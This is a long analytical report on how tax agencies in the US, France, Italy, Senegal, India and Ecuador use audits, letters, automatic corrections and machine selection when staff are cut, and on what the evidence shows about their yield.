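The IRS opened fewer audits of individuals in 2025, but sources differ on how many fewer. TIGTA reports a 30 per cent fall. Taxgirl, citing the same TIGTA report, gives counts that fell from about 387,000 to about 307,000, or 21 per cent. The Taxpayer Advocate Service counted more than 120,000 fewer new audits, according to a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. That count fits the 30 per cent figure better, although it may include businesses.

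Part of this fall came from the Small Business/Self-Employed Division's decision to stop opening new audits from March 2025 until the end of September, because it was unsure what resources it would have. The number of new audits in 2025 may therefore understate what the remaining staff could have done that year. But it could overstate what staff can do in 2026, since many who resigned left during or after the summer of 2025.

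Audits that began before the cuts kept the totals up for a while. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, fewer than the year before, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*. *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that corporate audits still produced unusually large proposed adjustments. If an agency drops its weakest cases first, the tax it recovers will fall proportionally less than the number of audits.

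Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12 per cent in the first five months of fiscal year 2026. This is weak evidence that audits have recovered, because enforcement revenue can rise while the number of audits falls. In fiscal year 2025, 87 per cent of it came from collecting tax that the IRS had already assessed, and the agency had recently restarted automated collection notices that it had paused during the pandemic.

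### Flags that do not need a full audit

The IRS also flags returns through its Automated Underreporter programme, which compares them with what employers, banks and brokers have reported about the taxpayer. If a bank reports $4,000 in interest and the taxpayer reports none, for example, the IRS may send a notice proposing extra tax. The taxpayer can agree or explain the difference.

Revenue from this programme fell only slightly, from $4.0 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $3.9 billion in 2025, while revenue from audits rose and fell sharply. The programme's revenue may have been steadier partly because the work is simpler. A mismatch already comes with an amount and a supporting document, while an examiner looking at a partnership often has to find both. But revenue does not show whether staff worked most of the mismatches or only the most valuable ones. Measuring that backlog would require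 comparing the number of mismatches found with the number worked.

### A model that may have no auditors

The 2025 cuts may also have kept a new model for ranking returns out of use. One IRS official warned GAO that the model might go unused for lack of auditors. GAO published the warning in March 2026 but did not name the model or report that the IRS had cancelled it.

A year earlier, TIGTA had described a model of this type that the IRS was still testing for individual returns. In a pilot, audits based on the model found more tax per hour but were also more likely to end with no change to the return, and managers had not decided whether to use it. If the official meant this model, its mixed results may have mattered as well as the staff cuts.

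Leaving such a model unused can be sensible when there are no audits for it to guide. But if the IRS still does some audits, a good ranking becomes more valuable as their number falls, because each badly chosen case uses a larger share of the examiners' remaining hours. The official's warning therefore makes most sense for a programme that has lost nearly all its examiners.

IRS officials also told GAO that fewer audits will mean less data on audit outcomes. The agency may then be unable to train new models reliably, or to update old ones when tax law changes taxpayers' behaviour. With poorer models, examiners would spend more of their remaining hours on returns with nothing wrong. This is a prediction, and if the models did get worse, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was less data or the loss of AI specialists in the same year.

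### More flags or fewer staff?

For large partnerships, a rough estimate is that the fall in audits lowered the audit rate more than the growth in returns did. Between tax years 2011 and 2023, the audit rate fell by a factor of at least 27. The number of returns rose by a factor of 2.4, while the number of audits fell from about 3,800 to fewer than 335, a factor of more than 11. If the IRS had still done 3,800 audits, it would have audited about 1.1 per cent of the 2023 returns, more than ten times the actual rate. The 2023 rate could rise as more audits open, but this delay explains little of the fall, because the rate was already down to 0.1 per cent for tax year 2019.

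The fall in audits therefore contributed much more than the growth in returns. The most likely reason for the fall is a lack of staff. In 2023, before most of the new money had taken effect, the IRS said it lacked the resources to deal with the growth of partnerships. But these figures do not separate the effect of a staff shortage from that of other changes, such as managers assigning examiners to different work or audits taking longer.

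There is no sign that AI flags caused the shortage. The audit rate had collapsed before the Large Partnership Compliance programme began, and the IRS limited the programme to what its classifiers and examiners could handle. The letter campaign produced more flags than the IRS could pursue, but those came from a simple check of balance sheets.

Most of the recent fall in partnership audits also came before the 2025 cuts, so the cuts do not explain it. The IRS started 5,120 fewer of these audits in fiscal year 2025 than in fiscal year 2023, and 86 per cent of that drop came in fiscal year 2024, when its enforcement workforce was growing. A shortage of staff who could audit partnerships, together with the reorganisation, fits this timing better than a general staff shortage. Poor flags may have made the problem worse, since examiners closed at least 33 audits of very large partnerships without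 finding anything to change.

The cuts will matter more from now on. The IRS had hoped to audit 1 per cent of large partnerships for tax year 2026, or about 4,700 of a projected 469,800. That plan assumed the full $79.4 billion that Congress granted the agency in 2022, of which about $26 billion remains. The unit that audits partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than 200 within the year, nearly half of them revenue agents. Its managers say they will have to reconsider the target. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut enforcement by another 18 per cent, according to Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*.

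## Does better selection let fewer auditors find as much tax?

An agency that has lost auditors can still find as much tax if those who remain find more per hour. Supporters of machine selection think models can make this possible, starting with no-change audits, which use up staff hours, bring in nothing and waste compliant taxpayers' time. If a model replaces some of those audits with better ones, the same staff find more tax and trouble fewer honest people. TIGTA reports that the IRS Commissioner told Congress in February 2024 that AI already in use at the agency could reduce no-change audits.

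Better selection has to bring a large gain to make up for big staff cuts. If an agency loses a fifth of its auditors, the rest must find 25 per cent more tax per hour to keep the total steady. If it loses a third, they must find 50 per cent more.

### An estimate from past audits in Italy

The most encouraging estimate comes from Italy, where replacing the least productive 10 per cent of audits with cases chosen by a trained algorithm would have raised detected evasion by 38 per cent, according to the International Growth Centre. A gain of that size would make up for losing about 28 per cent of audit hours. But the estimate is based on past audits, and no auditors worked the replacement cases to test it.

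In such a study, the researchers train a supervised model on some of the agency's past audits and test how well it predicts the results of the rest. They then replace the least productive tenth of the audits in the record with the returns that the model ranks highest, and recalculate the total tax found.

The agency may never have audited the replacement returns, so nobody knows what an audit of them would have found. The researchers have to assume that such audits would have found about as much as audits of similar returns did. Suppose two restaurants report the same sales and costs, and an inspector audits one of them because a former waiter says the owner hides cash. The audit finds €50,000. A model given only the two returns will predict €50,000 for the other restaurant too, although nobody has accused its owner of hiding cash. The International Growth Centre lists this problem, which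 researchers call selective labels, among the risks of using AI in taxation, and recommends random audits to reduce it.

Random checks in France suggest how large the error could be. According to *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, the French tax directorate checked 539 randomly chosen firms in 2022. It corrected the tax in 23.7 per cent of these checks, compared with 33.6 per cent of targeted ones. The average amount was €17,592 for a random check and €131,700 for a targeted one. A model that applied the results of targeted checks to unchecked firms would overestimate what those firms owe several times over.

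This comparison is rough because the random sample came from a few trades, such as repair shops and makers of dental supplies (Feld, 2026, *Rapport d'information sur les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques*, a report for the finance committee of the French National Assembly). Still, the figures also support the view that choosing cases well helps a lot, whether a person or a model chooses them.

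The Italian gain also depends on a small number of returns. Suppose that 1,000 audits find €10 million. Even if the worst 100 found nothing, their replacements would have to find €3.8 million, or €38,000 each, to raise the total by 38 per cent. That is nearly four times the average for the original audits. A few very large cases could make this possible, but if the model overestimates the tax from those 100 replacements by half, about a third of the gain disappears.

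The estimate also depends on how the researchers pick the audits to remove. If they use the actual results, which a manager planning next year's audits wouldn't have, the estimate is an upper limit. The researchers also have to assume that the new audits take no longer than the old ones, although proving a large evasion may take more work than finding nothing. They also assume that auditors will pursue the model's cases as readily as their own.

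### How the IRS could find more tax and more correct returns

In an IRS pilot, a model for selecting individual returns appeared to produce more tax per audit hour but also a higher no-change rate. The agency began work on the model around January 2020, using the same data as for its model that suggests which issues to examine. As of May 2025, managers had not decided whether to deploy the selection model.

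The two results are compatible because the no-change rate doesn't reflect how much money the other audits find. Suppose the IRS carries out 100 audits of 20 hours each. With its current method, 30 end with no change and the other 70 find $5,000 each. With the new model, 45 end with no change and the other 55 find $8,000 each. These figures are invented because TIGTA gives only the direction of the pilot's results.

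| | Current method | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with no change | 30 | 45 |
| Audits that find more tax | 70 | 55 |
| Average extra tax in those audits | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Total extra tax | $350,000 | $440,000 |
| Extra tax per hour | $175 | $220 |

Here the yield per hour rises by 26 per cent, while the number of people whom the IRS audits for nothing rises by half.

No-change audits tend to close sooner than others, which could also contribute to the result but cannot explain it alone. If a short audit that finds nothing replaces a productive one, the IRS still spends hours on it and gets no tax. The model must therefore lead to larger adjustments, or to audits that take less time than current audits with the same outcome.

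Larger adjustments seem more likely if the model looks for unusual amounts, as the IRS's other recent models do. It would then flag some very large errors and many correct returns.

Whether the IRS should use such a model depends on what it wants from audits. Its policy is to select returns in the way that best promotes voluntary compliance, which requires treating all groups of taxpayers fairly as well as using staff efficiently. The pilot model does well on tax per hour but badly on the Commissioner's aim of fewer no-change audits. TIGTA suggested that the IRS consider adding an algorithm that factors in potential extra tax when selecting returns. That might raise the yield further, but it would not necessarily reduce audits of compliant taxpayers.

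### An algorithm against inspectors in Senegal

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested machine selection in Senegal's annual audit programme, with the officials who had to carry out the audits. Tax inspectors selected half of the cases, and an algorithm selected the rest. The algorithm was a transparent risk score, simpler than the trained model in the Italian research.

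The researchers had a lot of newly digitised data. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists tax returns, customs records, government payments to firms, and reports that firms file about their customers and suppliers. Such records can be used to compare what a firm declares with what others say they paid it. The data on case selection cover the audit programmes of 2018 to 2020.

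The algorithm did worse than the inspectors. Officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had selected it, and the algorithm's audits detected 47 per cent less evasion and were less cost-effective. Inspectors who pick their own cases can use the threat of an audit to demand bribes, which is one reason to take selection away from them, but the algorithm did not reduce corruption. Firms also rated the audits it selected less favourably, according to the International Growth Centre.

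Bachas and colleagues published another version of the paper through the Centre for Economic Policy Research in 2025, with gaps of 18 percentage points in audits carried out and 89 per cent in evasion detected. The International Growth Centre's summary also uses the 18-point figure. The lower figures are very probably current, because they appear in the World Bank's September 2025 version and in the January 2026 replication files, which World Bank staff checked by rerunning the analysis. The algorithm does worse in both versions, but the change from 89 to 47 per cent suggests that the size of the evasion gap depends heavily on the method of analysis.

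Part of the 47 per cent gap may come from audits that never took place. Suppose officials carried out 60 of every 100 audits that inspectors selected and 43 of every 100 that the algorithm selected. If the comparison counts a missing audit as finding nothing, the algorithm's completed audits would have found about 26 per cent less evasion each than the inspectors', instead of 47 per cent less. The algorithm would still have chosen worse cases, but officials' reluctance to carry out its audits would account for much of the difference.

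Bachas and colleagues consider the results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. An inspector may know that a firm has opened a second warehouse or that its accountant has a bad reputation, but neither fact appears on a tax return. The researchers also estimated that replacing the simple score with a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so the score's simplicity is unlikely to be the only reason the experiment failed.

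The Senegalese and Italian results are compatible. In Italy the hypothetical algorithm replaced only the worst tenth of audits, while in Senegal the algorithm selected half of the programme and its choices were compared with those of inspectors. A model can be useful for replacing an agency's weakest audits even if it is a poor substitute for its inspectors. The Italian estimate also does not account for officials dropping cases that the algorithm selects, as Senegalese officials did with many.

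### Accurate flags that brought in no more tax in India

An algorithm can choose well and still make little difference, as happened with the Indian ghost firms. According to the International Growth Centre, one reason is that the models were trained on proxies, outcomes that stand in for the one that matters. For example, a model might be trained on firms whose tax registration officials have cancelled. Officials may cancel a registration because the firm sold fake invoices, but also because the owner retired without filing the right form. Even if the model predicts cancellations very accurately, its prediction is not evidence that a particular firm invoiced goods it never supplied, which an inspector has to prove to collect any money.

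The other reason, the audit teams' lack of resources and the friction in their workflow, matters especially with ghost firms, which have few assets and can close within months. If staff need weeks to turn a flag into a case, the firm may be gone even if the flag was right. The Cour des comptes says that French firms involved in value added tax (VAT) fraud also disappear so quickly that late checks often recover nothing.

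The Indian figures do not show how much each problem contributed. An agency could find out by giving a sample of flagged cases to a team with plenty of time. If that team also failed to collect more, the model was probably predicting the wrong thing.

### Data mining in France

France has used machine selection on a national scale for longer than most countries, and it publishes figures on what the selected cases bring in. Its tax directorate, the Direction générale des finances publiques, began data mining in 2016. A central team of 30 people compares tax returns with other records and with statistical estimates. When someone sells a flat, for instance, a model can estimate the flat's market value from its size and location, and flag the sale if the declared price is much lower.

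Every quarter the team sends local offices lists of returns with a particular kind of anomaly. Local staff sort the lists using what they know about the area and decide which cases to pursue. French statistics count every resulting case as a check, whether an official compares documents at a desk or spends weeks going through a company's accounts on site. In 2024 the directorate carried out nearly 280,000 checks on businesses and about 1.12 million on individuals, and most were desk checks.

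The directorate set a target for 50 per cent of checks to come from data mining, at first to encourage staff who were reluctant to use the lists. Its figures in Feld's report show that it passed the target for businesses in 2022 and for individuals in 2024.

| Share of checks from data mining | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 13.9% | 32.5% | 52.4% | 56% | 56% | 57.3% |
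| Individuals | – | – | – | 40.3% | 53% | 63.1% |

The directorate told the Cour des comptes that it now saw 50 per cent as more of a ceiling than a floor, because relying heavily on data mining could lead staff to neglect other sources and leave parts of the economy unchecked. Both shares have since risen further above 50 per cent. The directorate told Feld that the figure was now an indicator and no longer a target, but unions told her that managers in many offices still ask staff to use the lists.

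In 2023 data mining produced 44 per cent of all checks but only €2.1 billion, or 13.8 per cent, of the tax and penalties that the directorate assessed. Checks that local staff chose themselves brought in €16,676 on average, nearly five times the €3,473 average for checks from data mining.

That ratio is somewhat unfair to data mining. The second average includes the audits of France's largest companies, which a separate national directorate selects without using the central lists. The Cour des comptes also calculated the average without them:

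| Average tax and penalties per check | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From data mining | €4,603 | €3,473 |
| Chosen by staff | €17,999 | €16,676 |
| Chosen by staff, without the largest companies | €13,542 | €13,056 |

Excluding the largest companies, the average check chosen by staff brought in 3.8 times as much as one chosen by data mining in 2023, up from 2.9 times in 2022. The average for data mining fell by a quarter between those years. The central team may have already found the most valuable anomalies, or more of the checks may have concerned individuals, who usually owe less than firms.

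### Worse choices, or smaller and quicker cases?

Most of the income tax flags are right, so the low yield there does not seem to be a sign of poor selection. In 2023, 65 per cent of the income tax cases on the lists led to an increase in tax. The figure was 80 per cent for lists on tax reductions and credits, and 93 per cent for a list on wrongly reported relief for rental investments. In about 80 per cent of the cases that regional staff handled, investigators corrected the return for the reason the algorithm had given.

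Income tax flags tend to be correct but lead to little extra tax each. Most cases from data mining are desk checks on a single point, such as a credit the taxpayer was not entitled to. Even if such a check corrects the return every time, it may never bring in as much as a full audit of a company.

The lists for inheritance and gift tax do less well, partly because the system makes poor use of information from notaries. For example, the algorithm may flag a widow who filed no inheritance return but owes nothing, because it lacks the information that the couple's marriage contract left everything to her. The directorate has not evaluated its lists for business taxes, although it relied on data mining most heavily for businesses until 2025.

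The way the directorate credits cases also makes data mining look less productive. It credits a case to data mining only if no official had already opened it, and it removes cases from the lists if local offices' search tool has also found them. This is a sensible way to measure what data mining adds, but it means that the obvious large cases, which both methods would find, all count towards the staff's average.

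Nobody has measured how long each case takes, so it is unclear whether the smaller amounts matter. Excluding the largest companies, a check selected by data mining brings in about 27 per cent as much as one chosen by staff, so it yields more per hour only if it takes less than about 27 per cent of the time. The Cour des comptes thinks the data-mining cases are probably quick and free up time for harder ones, but says this is unproven. If they take as long as the others, it wants the directorate to reconsider how many it does.

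Even comparing average yields per hour could mislead a manager deciding what staff should do next. Local officials presumably start with their best leads, such as tips from the police or informers. If they gave up data mining and chose another 600,000 cases themselves, those cases would probably bring in much less than €13,056 each. The directorate would need to compare the next case on a data-mining list with the next case staff would choose.

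Its computer systems make such comparisons difficult. One records the amount corrected but little about why the check began. Another relies on staff to enter the reason for a correction by hand, and the reason is missing for 5 to 10 per cent of checks. A replacement called Pilat should follow each case from selection to collection. The directorate planned to introduce it in 2022 but began in late 2025, and expects to finish by the end of 2027.

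### Did data mining make up for the staff cuts?

The French government regularly says that better selection has let fewer auditors find as much tax. According to Feld, it argues that data mining made the tax service efficient enough to absorb staff cuts without harming the quality of its checks. The directorate says that its central team of 30 allowed it to move 500 posts to other work. It also points out that the yield per member of audit staff rose 27 per cent, from €1.5 million in 2015 to €1.9 million in 2024.

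Feld argues that the directorate has overestimated what AI can bring in and has used those estimates to justify excessive staff cuts. She wants 2,000 more audit posts by 2029, a 50 per cent limit on the share of checks that come from data mining, and an evaluation of the claimed efficiency gains before any reorganisation that relies on them. A 2023 plan promised 1,500 more posts by 2027, but by the end of 2025 audit staff had grown by only 42.

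Her main evidence is the decline in thorough audits. Between 2015 and 2025, in-depth examinations of individuals' finances fell by 54.7 per cent and on-site audits of company accounts by 38.7 per cent. The tax and penalties from on-site and other in-depth audits fell from €12.1 billion to €9.7 billion, while those from desk checks rose by 54 per cent to €7.4 billion. Feld argues that data mining compares information the state already has, whereas serious fraudsters hide the important information from the state. The directorate partly agrees. It told her that data mining cannot, by its nature, gather evidence that proves fraud.

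But revenue can rise even when auditors do fewer thorough audits. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of full on-site audits of company accounts fell by 18.6 per cent, while revenue from on-site audits rose by 11.5 per cent. The Cour des comptes suggests that staff chose their cases better, concentrated on large ones and dropped some audits that were not worth doing. This is evidence for good selection in general more than for data mining, which mainly produces desk checks. Feld also objects to using 2019 as a starting point, because results were unusually low that year, partly because of a change in how the directorate counts them.

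Fewer auditors found less tax in real terms, on a rough comparison of the totals. Assessed tax and penalties, plus refunds that the directorate refused to pay, fell from €21.2 billion in 2015 to €20.1 billion in 2024. Prices rose by 19.7 per cent over that time, so the real value fell by about a fifth. The directorate says the 2015 figure is misleading because it includes €2.7 billion from a temporary scheme for people who came forward about undeclared foreign accounts. Without that money, the real fall is about 10 per cent.

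Each auditor may have found a little more tax. The directorate's 27 per cent rise in yield per head, which seems to leave out the foreign accounts, is about 6 per cent after inflation. With those accounts included, real yield per head fell by about 6 per cent. Audit staff fell by 19 per cent between 2015 and 2024, the directorate told the Cour des comptes, or by 16 per cent on a newer count in Feld's report. To make up for that, each remaining employee would have had to find roughly 19 to 23 per cent more in real terms.

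This test is somewhat too harsh because the counting method changed. Until 2019 the directorate counted the amounts it first notified to taxpayers. Since then it has counted what remains after advisory committees review the disputes, which gives a lower figure for the same work. But data mining cannot account for all of any gain per head, because the directorate also began to receive far more information from other countries and moved staff towards large cases.

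In 2025 the total rose slightly to about €20.7 billion, excluding a single refused VAT refund of about €4.85 billion, and the amount collected stayed at €11.4 billion. Audit staff also grew by 1.2 per cent that year, so the increase does not clearly show that selection improved.

A lower total could also mean that taxpayers now evade less. France began to deduct income tax from wages in 2019, which leaves employees less to get wrong or hide. The Cour des comptes therefore declines to call the past decade a success or a failure until the directorate has estimated how much tax goes unpaid. The directorate assigned three statisticians to that work in September 2024, compared with about 20 people in Australia.

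Feld blames the staff shortage for this delay too, and questions where the directorate has put the staff it has. Its figures seem to show that since 2022 it has substantially strengthened the teams that research and select cases, while the number of on-site auditors has kept falling.

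## Can letters, automatic corrections and AI assistants reduce the work?

If better case selection can't fully make up for lost auditors, an agency can try to spend less staff time on each flag. It can write to the taxpayer, correct the return automatically, or give staff software that does some of their sorting, reading and drafting. All three reduce the work of triage and audits, but some of that work comes back later as replies, phone calls, objections and appeals.

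Suppose the invented agency stops triaging 10,000 of its flags, which would take 10,000 hours, and sends those taxpayers a letter instead. If 30 per cent reply and each reply takes half an hour, staff spend 1,500 hours on replies. If 2 per cent start a formal dispute that takes ten hours, disputes add 2,000 hours, and the agency saves 6,500 hours overall. But if the flags are poor and 10 per cent of the taxpayers dispute them, the disputes alone take 10,000 hours, as long as the triage would have taken.

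### Letters to the customers of fake suppliers

Ecuador's tax authority, the SRI, also struggled to collect from ghost firms before they disappeared. In 2016 it began writing to the ghost firms' customers instead. A company that has claimed false costs usually has real sales and premises, so it can't easily vanish. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) analyses the results.

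The SRI first had to identify the fake suppliers. It listed candidates using audits, whistle-blowers and tax records, looking especially for firms that reported little or no income although other firms had listed them as large suppliers. It tried to reach each candidate at its registered address and by email, published the names of those it couldn't find, and let them prove that they existed. This process eliminated about 7 per cent of the candidates and left 811 ghost firms. The checks mattered because ten ghost firms had issued a quarter of all the fake receipts, so one wrongly listed supplier could have led to false accusations against many customers.

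The SRI then emailed 2,382 notices to 1,589 companies about their corporate income tax returns for 2010 to 2015. It mostly chose companies with large ghost deductions, and the median amount challenged per notice was about $181,000. Each notice listed the costs the company had claimed, the costs the SRI had calculated and the difference. The company had ten working days to file an amended return and pay the tax, interest and fines.

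Within 90 days, companies had answered 25.4 per cent of the notices with an amended return that lowered their reported costs. These 460 companies reported $20.6 million more tax, 81 per cent more than on their original returns and an average of more than $44,000 per company. Carrillo and colleagues measured the tax that companies reported, and some companies may not have paid it, although the International Growth Centre describes the $20.6 million as back payments.

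The researchers compared each company's amended return with its original and had no randomly chosen control group. This comparison shows the effect of the notices only if the companies would not have corrected their old returns anyway. There is good evidence that they would not have. Such amendments were rare before the campaign, rose each time the SRI sent a large batch of notices, and did not rise among companies that had not bought from ghost firms. The companies that amended also cut the relevant costs by 98 cents for every dollar in the notice, which would be unlikely if they were acting on their own.

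Sending the notices cost almost nothing once the SRI had identified the ghost firms. The work before and after cost more, but the study doesn't estimate how much. More than 1,100 of the companies did not file a qualifying amendment within 90 days. Auditing them at 40 hours each would take about 45,000 hours, half of the invented agency's yearly capacity. These companies were also the more valuable cases on average, because those that amended tended to be smaller than the notified group as a whole.

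### When a letter works

A letter works best when the agency knows exactly what is wrong and the taxpayer can't offset the correction elsewhere on the return. An earlier campaign in Ecuador did not meet the second condition. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* that when the SRI told firms about revenue they had left out, the firms reported more revenue but also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar. A firm that admitted to $100,000 in missing sales therefore reported only about $4,000 more profit.

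The ghost-firm notices challenged the costs themselves. Some companies raised other costs in response, but total costs still fell by 72 cents for every dollar challenged. Companies did not systematically lower their reported revenue, perhaps because the SRI could check their sales against their customers' purchase records. An agency that plans a letter campaign should therefore compare the whole amended return with the original, not only the line it asked about, and a computer can do most of that comparison.

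The taxpayer also has to believe that an audit may follow. Suppose a firm owes $10,000 and would have to pay $15,000, including a penalty, if it ignored the letter and was then audited. In financial terms, it should pay up only if it thinks the chance of an audit is above two-thirds. Many taxpayers pay when the chance is much lower, out of honesty or worry, but a well-advised company may well make this calculation. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that some companies ignored the notices because they knew that the SRI had little capacity to follow up, although some emails may not have reached the right person.

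The IRS's letters to 483 partnerships led to no audits, even of the partnerships that never answered. An agency can avoid this by setting aside audit hours before it sends letters, though it does not need enough to audit everyone who fails to respond. In a campaign like Ecuador's, 4,000 hours would be enough to audit the 100 largest companies that did not respond.

The wording of the letter affects how much work it creates for staff. The IRS asked partnerships to explain a discrepancy, so someone had to read and judge every explanation. The SRI asked for an amended return, so companies that agreed with the notice corrected their own returns. Staff had to deal individually only with those that disagreed or did not answer.

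These results probably won't hold for much larger campaigns. Carrillo and colleagues expect less tax per notice if an agency writes to more and smaller customers, and ghost firms could start changing their names more often. Sending too many letters is also becoming easier. The French tax directorate's data-mining system can now automatically send taxpayers a request for information when their records conflict, according to Trescher (2025), in *L'appréhension de l'intelligence artificielle par la fiscalité française*. When sending letters takes no work, the time staff have to read the answers limits how large a campaign can be.

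### Changing a return without an audit

An automatic correction goes further than a letter because the agency changes the tax bill first and lets the taxpayer object afterwards. In the US, section 6213 of the Internal Revenue Code allows the IRS to do this for mathematical or clerical errors, which include wrong sums, some missing identification numbers and claims above a legal limit. For example, if a parent claims a credit for three children but gives identification numbers for only two, the IRS can remove the third child's credit and send a notice.

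The taxpayer then has 60 days to ask the IRS to reverse the change, and the IRS must reverse it if asked. If the IRS still wants to collect the tax, it has to use the ordinary procedure, in which the taxpayer can go to the Tax Court before paying. A taxpayer who misses the 60 days generally loses that chance and has to pay first and then claim a refund.

When someone objects to an automatic correction, a person has to review the case. Automatic correction therefore saves the most work when the rule is so exact that few people have grounds to object, as with a claim above a fixed limit. It is unsuitable for claims flagged by risk scores, because an unusual claim may be correct. Australia's automated welfare debts went wrong partly because the government treated estimates of people's income as fact.

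A low rate of objections is weak evidence that the corrections were right. Some taxpayers will not have understood the notice, and others will have moved and never received it. The same problem affects the IRS's mail audits, where a taxpayer's silence counts as a successful audit. An agency could measure its real error rate by having staff check a random sample of the corrections nobody objected to.

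The IRS's Automated Underreporter programme is more cautious because it only proposes a change at first. Trescher reports that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has stated that the tax directorate's data mining will never automatically schedule an audit or produce a decision that binds a taxpayer.

### Automated triage in the US and France

The IRS's triage model for individual returns freed 14 human classifiers for audits, and IRS managers estimate that this could add $26.1 million a year in assessments. The model has better evidence behind it than the Line Anomaly Recommender, because the IRS compared it with manual classification in a controlled pilot before adopting it. But TIGTA found that the IRS has had no adequate process for checking the model's performance since then. The IRS agreed to set one up, subject to staffing constraints.

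Reassigning the 14 classifiers directly saves staff time, while the $26.1 million is a forecast of what they will find. Its accuracy depends on how good the former classifiers are at auditing and on whether the model adds work for other examiners. The model does not explicitly calculate the tax at stake, so an examiner may have to discard unusual suggestions that involve little tax. At 1,500 hours each, the 14 people supply 21,000 hours a year. If weak suggestions added half an hour to each audit, 42,000 audits would use up that saving.

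The model was cheap by comparison. The IRS awarded two contracts totaling $7.9 million, which ran for just over five years, or about $1.5 million a year. Even if the reassigned classifiers brought in only a tenth of the estimated assessments, that would exceed the yearly cost of the contracts, though it might not also cover the classifiers' salaries.

France reports a much larger reduction in staff. The Cour des comptes (2024), in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques*, says that choosing cases for tax checks took the equivalent of 427 fewer full-time staff in 2023 than in 2018, while the number of cases proposed stayed about the same.

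The money saved fell short of the plan, however. The tax directorate and a state IT agency had promised savings from five AI systems in return for public funding, and had to report on them each year:

| AI system | Planned saving in 2022 | Reported saving in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining for tax checks | €27.8 million | €16.3 million |
| Detection of pools and buildings from aerial photographs | €10.5 million | No data |
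| Chatbot for taxpayers | €5.0 million | €2.2 million |
| Chatbot for government suppliers, and a tool for checking state spending | €3.4 million | €1.9 million |
| Total | €46.6 million | €20.4 million |

Data mining apparently freed more posts than planned by 2022, and its savings seem to have fallen short because each post cost less than half of what the directorate had assumed. The directorate had put the cost at €79,400 a year, but the actual figure in 2022 was €36,000. The planned saving equals 350 posts at the assumed cost, and the reported saving equals about 450 at the actual cost.

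Review capacity depends more on what happened to those posts. The IRS moved its classification staff to audits. The French directorate told the Cour des comptes in a later inquiry that it had moved 500 posts to other work, but according to the 2024 report, it gave up the posts as a budget saving. If the report is right, the model made triage cheaper without adding any auditors. A smaller French project automated the sorting of reports that professionals must file about suspected fraud and money laundering, which allowed 25 people to move to investigations.

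Better triage can increase the total workload. The Cour des comptes notes that better data-mining models would uncover more fraud with the same number of checks, and each case leads to a tax demand, perhaps a dispute, and then collection. An agency that improves its hit rate should expect to need more people for these later steps.

### Finding swimming pools from the air

France's aerial detection project shows this effect more clearly, because it found more untaxed property than people did and made more mistakes. A swimming pool there usually raises the owner's property tax, and many owners do not declare theirs. In 2022 the tax directorate launched Foncier innovant, a system that looks for undeclared pools and buildings in the national mapping agency's public aerial photographs.

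The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, described the steps in an April 2024 report. A neural network first sorts the pixels of a photograph into classes such as building or water, then turns them into outlines of individual buildings and pools. Software compares these outlines with the land register, building permits and the owners' declarations. An employee checks every mismatch, and if they confirm it, the directorate asks the owner to correct the record on the tax website.

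In a 2022 pilot in nine French départements, staff confirmed more than 20,000 new taxable pools. In 2023, the directorate extended the project to the rest of mainland France and identified 122,533 owners of taxable pools, worth about €43 million a year in tax, according to figures that Trescher takes from the Sénat. The Sénat also discusses extending the project to garages, garden sheds and verandas.

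The Cour des comptes found that the system had a larger margin of error than the land surveyors who previously did this work. Trescher, citing the same report, says the system still produced many false positives, which staff had to remove. But the national total counts only pools found to be taxable, so calculating an error rate would also require the number of flags that staff rejected.

The staff time lost to those errors depends on how long each check takes. If half of the flags had been wrong, staff would have checked about 245,000 to find 122,533 pools. At an assumed ten minutes each, that is about 41,000 hours, or a year's work for 27 full-time staff. Each pool brings in about €350 a year, so the checks would be well worth the money. When checks are quick and the tax recurs every year, an agency can accept a hit rate that would be too low for 40-hour audits.

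Even so, the project does not seem to have reduced the work. The directorate had promised to cut 300 posts because of it, but its 2022 data showed no cuts, with no explanation. The Cour des comptes says that cheaper detection increased the workload, at least temporarily, because staff had more properties to verify and bring into compliance. The increase may fade once the directorate deals with the old undeclared pools, because a registered pool is taxed every year without a new flag. The mapping agency also photographs only a third of the départements each year, which spreads out the new flags.

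The revenue forecasts were also too optimistic. The directorate had predicted an extra €130 million a year by 2022 without explaining the figure. In the pilot that year, the system produced €4.4 million in recurring tax and €5.7 million in corrections to earlier bills, and the directorate then lowered its national forecast to €40 million a year. The Sénat nevertheless calls the project an undeniable success, because the tax it billed was already nearly twice the initial €24 million investment. That comparison does not appear to include the staff time spent on checks.

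### What AI assistants do for tax staff

Generative AI could shorten audits by summarising long contracts, searching thousands of documents for a payment, or drafting letters to taxpayers. There is less published evidence for this than for letters or image detection, and many of the figures don't measure auditors' time.

The IRS's 2025 list of 126 AI uses includes automatic summaries of meetings, according to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most were still in development. The IRS had not stated what benefit it expected from more than a quarter of the 126, which makes it hard to judge later whether they saved time. GAO also found that the list omitted AI tools that officials said they used to help build criminal tax cases. The IRS research group that supports AI work lost 63 employees who had spent some or all of their time on that work.

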